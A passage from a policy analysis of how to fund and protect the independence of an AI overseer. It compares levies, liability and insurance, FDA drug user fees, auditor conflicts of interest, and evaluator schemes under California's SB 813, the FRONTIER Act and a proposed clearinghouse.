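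Hourly charges can discourage developers from asking for help early. At the US nuclear regulator's rate of $337 an hour, 400 hours spent testing a half-trained model would cost about $135,000, and the developer would pay again for the full test before release. Anthropic earns that much in about a minute, so the charge would not deter it, but a start-up might well wait. The early test is more useful because a model is easier to change before training ends. The overseer could fund a fixed number of early hours through the levy. Other developers would then pay for some work they did not cause, but the limit on free hours would keep that cross-subsidy small.

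A threshold gives developers a reason to stay just below it. A company planning a training run of 1.1 × 10^26 operations could stop at 9.9 × 10^25 and owe nothing under a law with SB 53's threshold. Few companies would accept a weaker model to avoid a levy of a few million dollars, but the levy adds to the cost of the other duties that begin at the same point. Companies are more likely to reduce what counts towards the threshold, as savings institutions did when they replaced deposits with borrowing. After Congress widened the base for deposit insurance in 2010, a study that Shoukry cites found that banks moved back towards deposits. An AI law could similarly count the computing power used for experiments and for generating training data, as well as for the final run.

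Fixed charges burden new companies most, as the earlier comparison of equal shares showed, and the losses of smaller banks suggest that risk-based charges can do the same. France softened its workers' compensation rules for small employers. In the period that Lengagne and Afrite studied, firms with more than 200 workers paid rates based entirely on their own record, while the smallest firms, and all firms in their first three years, paid their industry's average rate. An AI levy could similarly give new developers the average risk score for a few years. That would protect them from a high charge based on one bad month, but reckless entrants would pay no more than careful ones during the years when the overseer knew least about them.

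### Liability and insurance

Courts already make companies pay damages for harm after it happens. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) identifies four considerations in choosing between liability and direct regulation: whether companies know more about the risk than the regulator, whether they could pay for the harm, whether victims would sue, and what each system costs to run.

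Developers probably know more than anyone else about their own models, which favours liability, but the other considerations mostly favour regulation when the possible harm is very large. Suppose the $50 billion disaster could happen to a developer with $2 billion of assets. It cannot lose more than it has, so its expected liability would be $2 million a year instead of $50 million. If victims could trace the harm to its model only half the time, its expected liability would be $1 million. Cutting the risk by a tenth would then reduce its expected damages by $0.1 million a year and the expected harm to the public by $5 million. A company with Anthropic's $131 billion could pay for the same disaster in full, so liability would give it a much stronger reason to be careful.

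A risk-based levy could therefore matter more to a poorly funded developer than to a rich one. If the poorly funded developer had a third of the total score, the same cut would save it $1.3 million in levy payments, thirteen times what it would save in damages. But it would also struggle most to pay a $19 million bill, and a levy that drove it out of business would mainly benefit its larger competitors.

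*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) shows why using liability and regulation together is generally better than relying on either alone. Regulation falls short because the regulator lacks knowledge about the risk, and liability falls short because some companies escape a lawsuit or cannot pay damages. Shavell argues that activities with significant hazards to health or the environment should be directly constrained in important ways. Frontier AI seems to fit that description, at least where a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

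Liability insurance could turn uncertain future damages into a yearly premium. *Operational Agency* (2026) predicts that insurers will tie premiums to specific safety practices. It says cyber insurance developed in this way, from broad, expensive policies into specialised ones that require particular security controls. A premium that fell when a developer improved its safeguards would give the developer an incentive that an ordinary levy does not. Unlike the saving under the risk-scored levy, this saving would not depend on what rivals did.

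There are reasons to doubt that insurance will soon lead developers to spend more on safety. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), insurance brokers generally expect existing policies to cover most or all of the AI-related losses seen so far. If insurers did not account for AI risk when pricing those policies, a careful developer and a careless one may pay the same. Insurers of workplace injuries have also done less than economic theory predicts, and Philipsen and Faure found that their efforts to monitor employers had generally been modest. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) warns that after a cyber incident, policyholders and insurers sometimes turn to lawyers before engineers and bury forensic findings that could become evidence of negligence. It recommends easy, anonymised reporting to a government database.

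A levy helps mainly by paying for information that liability and insurance depend on but do not reliably produce. Test results could help insurers set premiums, and records of past incidents could help courts decide whether a developer took reasonable care. The overseer would have to decide how much of this information to share, because developers will give testers less access if they expect the results to be used in a lawsuit.

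If the overseer also wants to reward careful developers, it could give those with complete records and few failed tests an earlier place in the review queue. On the earlier assumption about a new model's revenue, finishing a required review one day sooner is worth $9.1 million to a large developer, about seven times the saving from a 10 per cent cut in its risk score. The overseer should not shorten their tests, because a good record on last year's model is weak evidence about a more capable one.

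## Whether fee funding compromises the overseer

On the earlier assumption about a new model's revenue, a large developer would gain about $9.1 million for each day an overseer cuts from a required review. Critics of fee funding worry that a company with so much at stake will use its payments to influence the overseer's work. It could threaten to stop paying, or offer to pay more for quicker reviews. Even without threats, staff who know their salaries come from three or four companies might start treating those companies as customers.

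Defenders of fees answer that tax funding exposes an overseer to other pressures. A dispute in Congress unrelated to AI can leave an agency short of staff, and CAISI's $10 million a year depends on votes in Congress. Developers can also lobby the legislators who set an agency's budget, so an agency that takes no industry money can still be subject to industry influence.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has worked under both pressures for more than thirty years, and its experience is the closest thing to a test of the two claims.

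### What drug companies get for their fees

Drug companies have paid fees to the FDA since 1992 under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA), and in return the FDA committed to targets for how quickly it would decide on drug applications. American Action Forum's *Primer* describes the arrangement as a series of five-year negotiated agreements that pair fees with performance goals and public reporting. The FDA negotiates the terms with industry and publishes them in a commitment letter, and Congress then has to renew the law.

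The current, seventh agreement expires on 30 September 2027. In August 2026 the FDA released its proposed letter for fiscal years 2028 to 2032, according to Akin's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward*. In November a senior FDA official said the midterm elections were unlikely to affect the renewal (RAPS's *FDA official expects user fee reauthorization despite midterm shakeup*).

Fees now pay for most of the FDA's drug review programme. The Alliance for Patient Access (2025) puts their share of the cost at about 75 per cent in fiscal year 2023, and ITIF's *Preserving PDUFA Is Critical for US Biopharmaceutical Innovation* (2025) gives roughly 70 per cent. Reviews have become much faster. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026), the average review took more than 29 months in 1992, and the median is now 12 months for standard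 applications and 8 months for priority ones. Comparing an average with a median probably exaggerates the fall, since a few very slow reviews raise an average much more than a median, but the change is still large.

The Chamber's requests for the next agreement suggest what payers bargain for. It wants the FDA to comment on a drug's label one to two months before the target date, and to meet about manufacturing three to six months before a company applies. It also supports an outside assessment of the FDA's first round of review, because it thinks the agency turns down too many applications that it later approves. Patients also gain from avoiding pointless delays, but these requests come from the side that wants approval, and companies make them when the agency needs a new agreement to keep most of its review budget.

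The fee formula itself gives the FDA little reason to approve a bad drug. According to FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Rates for Fiscal Year 2025* (2024), the agency first calculates a target for total fee revenue from a base amount, adjusted for factors such as workload, extra staff and an operating reserve. It then sets the fees so that 20 per cent of the total comes from applications and 80 per cent from annual programme fees on approved drugs. Companies owe the application fee whether or not the FDA approves the drug.

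Suppose, for illustration, that fees total $1 billion and 2,000 approved products share the $800 million of programme fees, at $400,000 each. If the FDA approves one more product, the fee per product falls by about $200 and the agency's income stays the same. However, the FDA does benefit from more applications to review, because its workload affects the total.

Fees have not protected the FDA from politics. ITIF reports that the Trump administration eliminated 3,500 FDA positions, nearly a fifth of the workforce, and warns that this could disrupt drug reviews. The industry's money did not give the agency control over its staffing. Fee funding also depends on Congress. Fees may only add to public funding, so the FDA has to meet legal conditions each year before it can collect and spend them. BIO (2026), the biotechnology industry's trade association, points out that the FDA loses the power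 to collect fees if Congress lets the law lapse.

Drug companies do not want the law to lapse, because a lapse would slow their own reviews. The Chamber is urging Congress to renew the law well before the deadline. Industry's influence therefore comes more from helping to write the terms than from threatening to stop paying.

### Approvals close to the deadline

The strongest evidence against this bargain concerns its deadlines. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that after 1992 the FDA's approvals bunched in the weeks just before the target dates. Compared with drugs approved at other times, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later leaving the market for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of later receiving a "black box" warning, the most serious the FDA requires.

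If 2 in 100 of the other drugs were later withdrawn, odds 5.5 times as high would mean about 10 in 100. The 5.5 estimate is very uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.3 to 27.8, because few drugs are ever withdrawn.

FDA staff wrote to the journal that the agency's records did not support the result. The researchers corrected errors in their data but stood by their conclusion. In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline. Their data on the FDA's advisory committees suggested that deadlines cut short discussion late in a review.

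Another possible explanation is that reviewers may take longest over the most doubtful applications, which would then be decided near the deadline and cause more trouble later whatever the agency did. The bunching shows that deadlines changed when the FDA decided, but it is harder to show that they made the decisions worse.

Economists who studied review speed more generally also disagreed. *The Risk We Bear* (Olson, 2008) found that drugs with faster reviews had more reports of serious side effects. *Do Faster Food and Drug Administration Drug Reviews Adversely Affect Patient Safety?* (Grabowski and Wang, 2008) found no significant link after allowing for how widely people used each drug and how new it was.

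None of these studies isolates the effect of fee funding. The fees paid for more reviewers, which should make reviews better, but the targets that came with them may have made some reviews worse. A legislature could adopt fees without targets, although developers would have less reason to support the law.

When the FDA misses a target date, the drug stays off the market until the agency decides. Deadlines would matter more under OpenAI's proposal, because an evaluator who needed another week would lose the chance to influence the release. A law that has to include a deadline could at least pause it while the overseer waits for access or documents that the developer owes.

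### Auditors that the client hires

Drug companies cannot choose which agency reviews their products, but publicly traded companies choose their own auditors and pay them directly. Many proposals for AI would let developers do the same.

The results in financial auditing are not reassuring. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects US auditors, reported that in about 40 per cent of the company audits its inspectors reviewed for 2022, the auditor had signed an opinion despite at least one serious gap in the evidence (PCAOB (2024)). The figure was about 34 per cent in 2021 and 29 per cent in 2020.

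Hester Peirce, a member of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), called such rates troublingly high but "likely attributable to multiple causes" (Peirce (2024), in *SEC as EQCF*). Overworked or badly trained staff would also produce incomplete audits. Public companies also pay all of these auditors, so the inspections provide no comparison with auditors paid by someone else.

Credit ratings offer a comparison. Moody's began charging the companies whose bonds it rated in 1970, while Standard & Poor's went on charging investors until 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's while investors were paying it, and the gap closed after it started charging issuers. The increase in its ratings came from bonds where it had more to gain from rating generously,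 such as those with higher expected fees. This is fairly convincing evidence that the source of the money changed the ratings, though it does not establish which ratings were more accurate.

Some factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have to hire an auditor each year to measure their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state regulator to change the rules for a random half of the factories in their study, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They assigned auditors to those factories at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Other technicians repeated some of the auditors' measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more for accurate readings.

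Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories broke the limit for airborne particles, but repeat measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Auditors under the new rules were 80 per cent less likely to report a factory as compliant when it was not. The factories then cut their pollution, which suggests they had expected lenient audits before.

The experiment changed the payment, the assignment and the checking together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. It also relied on checks that may be difficult for AI overseers to carry out. A second technician can measure the same chimney, but two teams testing a model for dangerous abilities may get different results because one is better at drawing those abilities out.

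AI evaluators already worry about this conflict. Commenters told the US Commerce Department that auditors can become captured by the companies that hire them (NTIA, *Fund and Facilitate Growth of the Accountability Ecosystem*, 2024). Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* adds that many assessors are small, so losing one client hurts them more. Avani Desai, whose firm Schellman sells AI assurance, has described a White House AI accord's arrangements for independent assessments as a loophole and asked who will audit the auditors (Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*).

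Payment in kind raises a narrower problem. According to *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026), OpenAI's credits for METR paid for the use of a model from the same family as those involved in the attack. The credits could therefore affect how METR did its analysis even if they did not affect its willingness to criticise OpenAI.

### Separating payment from control

A statutory formula stops payers from negotiating their own bills. It also stops the overseer from raising its income by pleasing them. The drug fee formula, for example, stops the regulator from earning more by approving more drugs. Payers can still lobby over the formula when the legislature writes or renews it. A formula with no expiry date gives them fewer chances to do so, but if it is written for today's developers, it could become a poor fit within a few years.

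Multi-year budgets deal with the pressure from annual appropriations. The FDA publishes a five-year financial plan for its drug fees and can keep a reserve to cover a bad year. An AI overseer with five years of guaranteed income could hire specialists without worrying about the next stopgap funding bill. But a five-year budget is hard to increase, and an overseer might need twice as much money after a single jump in AI capabilities.

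A pooled fund breaks the link between one developer and one evaluator because every developer pays into the same account. It matters a great deal whether payment is compulsory. The professional institute for American accountants voluntarily set up and funded the Public Oversight Board, in consultation with the SEC. In 2000 the institute refused to pay for some of the board's reviews. Soon afterwards the SEC negotiated a new system privately with the institute and the five largest firms. According to a letter from the CFA Institute, which represents investment professionals, officials promised to consult the board but never did.

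Congress replaced that system with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which collects a compulsory charge from public companies. The charge protects the board from clients who refuse to pay, but not from legislators. Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks* reports a political fight in 2025 over whether to dismantle the board.

Neutral assignment removes the developer's choice of evaluator. A pooled fund does not do this by itself, and if developers can use it to hire whomever they like, evaluators still have a reason to please them. Anthropic has called for pooled funding together with licensing and safeguards against shopping for evaluators, according to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*. Fathom, an advocacy group, was the source of California's SB 813, so it has a stake in private verification.

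### Three schemes for AI evaluators

Governor Newsom signed California's SB 813 on 9 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final text, which gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set out how it will designate private verifiers (IVOs) and when it will suspend them. An earlier version, described in the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026), would have created a new state commission. The final version gives the work to an existing agency and includes no fee to fund it.

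Under the law, an IVO may accept payment from the company it assesses "at reasonable market rates", but the payment cannot depend on the result. Each year it must also report any funding changes that bear on its independence. Hiring an IVO is voluntary, but a developer might want to because a court can consider an audit when hearing a claim that the developer's model caused harm, although the audit does not settle the case. That gives the developer a reason to want the audit to be favourable. AB 1405, which Newsom signed on the same day, creates a state register of AI auditors with its own independence standards.

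The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require annual audits in which neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make any payment depend on the findings. The separate section on continuous assessment by IVOs has no such ban. Instead, the bill would require the Under Secretary running the scheme to write conflict-of-interest rules and to license only organisations that can show they are independent of the AI industry.

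A ban on paying for results leaves out the reward that probably matters most, which is getting hired again. Suppose an evaluator makes $400,000 a year in profit from a developer and expects to keep the work for five more years, so the client is worth $2 million to it. If a harsh report makes the developer 30 percentage points more likely to go elsewhere, writing that report costs the evaluator $600,000 on average. The developer has paid this year's fee in full and obeyed the law. (All the figures in this example are illustrative.)

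The FRONTIER Act does give IVOs a reason to be honest, because an IVO can lose its licence if models it has verified turn out to be unsafe, unless it reported the problem and recommended adequate fixes. If the evaluator in the example has five such clients, its licence is worth $10 million. An honest report is then more profitable if a lenient one would raise the chance of losing the licence by more than 6 percentage points. An evaluator may doubt that the risk is that high, since a dangerous model can go years without causing harm that anyone notices.

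Other parts of the bill affect this calculation. An IVO sends its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot ask for a gentler version first. The Under Secretary can also order another assessment to reproduce the findings, much as the technicians in Gujarat repeated measurements. However, the bill shields IVOs from almost all lawsuits over catastrophic harm, since an injured person would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence.

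The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes instead that developers carry liability insurance, because an insurer that misjudges a model loses its own capital. Developers would still look for the cheapest policy, but an insurer that charged too little would pay for the mistake, which an IVO under the FRONTIER Act mostly would not. By contrast, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* would protect developers from lawsuits over customers' misuse if they join a private scheme. Several private bodies would compete for their business, partly on cost. The proposal includes safeguards against a race to the bottom, and it would need them because developers would also be looking for an easy certificate.

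Of the three schemes, only the clearinghouse that the Federation of American Scientists proposed in September 2026 would take the choice of evaluator away from the developer. It would accredit auditors against minimum standards, help new firms enter the market and assign each audit itself. The evaluator in the example above would then lose nothing by writing a harsh report, provided the clearinghouse ignored complaints from the developer.

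The Federation's case against audits by federal agencies also applies to the proposed federal clearinghouse. It argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have exposed agencies to more partisan influence, and therefore wants them to supervise private auditors instead. But an administration could use the clearinghouse to steer strict auditors away from a company it favoured, or towards one it disliked. Drawing auditors by lot, as in Gujarat, would leave less room for this. The clearinghouse would need a separate list for each specialism, since an expert in software flaws should not test a model's knowledge of pathogens, and some lists might contain only two or three names.

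| Scheme | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | Must developers take part? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813 | The developer | The developer, at market rates | No |
| FRONTIER Act, annual audit | The developer | The developer | Yes, if large |
| FRONTIER Act, continuous assessment | The developer, from licensed IVOs | The developer | Yes, if very large |
| Federation of American Scientists' clearinghouse | The clearinghouse | Developers that opt in, through a fee | No |
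| Public overseer with a levy | The overseer | All covered developers, by formula | Yes |

No scheme in the table combines neutral assignment of private evaluators with compulsory payment. A legislature could combine them by having the clearinghouse assign evaluators for the FRONTIER Act's audits and funding both the assignments and the audits with a levy. Under cost causation, it should still charge each developer for its own audit, and the clearinghouse could collect that fee and pass it on to the evaluator. The developer's power to choose its evaluator threatens the evaluator's independence much more than the source of the fee does.

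### What a compulsory levy changes

A compulsory levy with a statutory formula removes the most direct threats to the overseer's independence. A developer cannot withhold money because it dislikes a finding, at least if the law makes it pay while it sues, and it cannot switch to a more lenient overseer. Letting the overseer spend the levy without an annual vote also protects it from stopgap budgets, but gives the legislature less control over the overseer's costs.

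Losing a payer would hurt the overseer less than it would hurt a private evaluator. In the three-developer example, suppose B stops building frontier models. The overseer loses the $22 million B paid under the Shapley value, but its costs fall by only $6 million, to $51 million. If the law lets it recalculate the bills, A's rises from $28 million to $42 million and C's from $7 million to $9 million. The overseer still has its full budget, but A now pays 82 per cent of it and has more reason to complain to legislators about how the overseer spends the money.

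Developers would also keep their influence over the terms. If the levy law expired every five years, as the drug fee law does, the industry could negotiate over it at each renewal. The FDA's experience is a reason to keep performance targets out of that negotiation, or at least to include targets for quality, such as how many dangerous abilities the overseer missed before release. Legislators could also require a minimum of public funding alongside the levy, as they do for drug fees, so that taxpayers' representatives keep a stake in the overseer's work.

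A levy would not stop developers from hiring evaluators away at salaries that a public body may struggle to match, and an evaluator who hopes to work for a company may be lenient when testing it. A legislature could require a waiting period before staff join a company they have tested, but that might make recruitment even harder.

Avoiding fees does not give an overseer access to the models. CAISI takes no fees from developers, but because its tests are voluntary, a developer that objected to a critical report could decline the next test. This probably gives developers more influence over a voluntary overseer than fees would. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to give their private evaluators timely access to unredacted records, staff and systems. A public overseer would need the same right, however it was funded.
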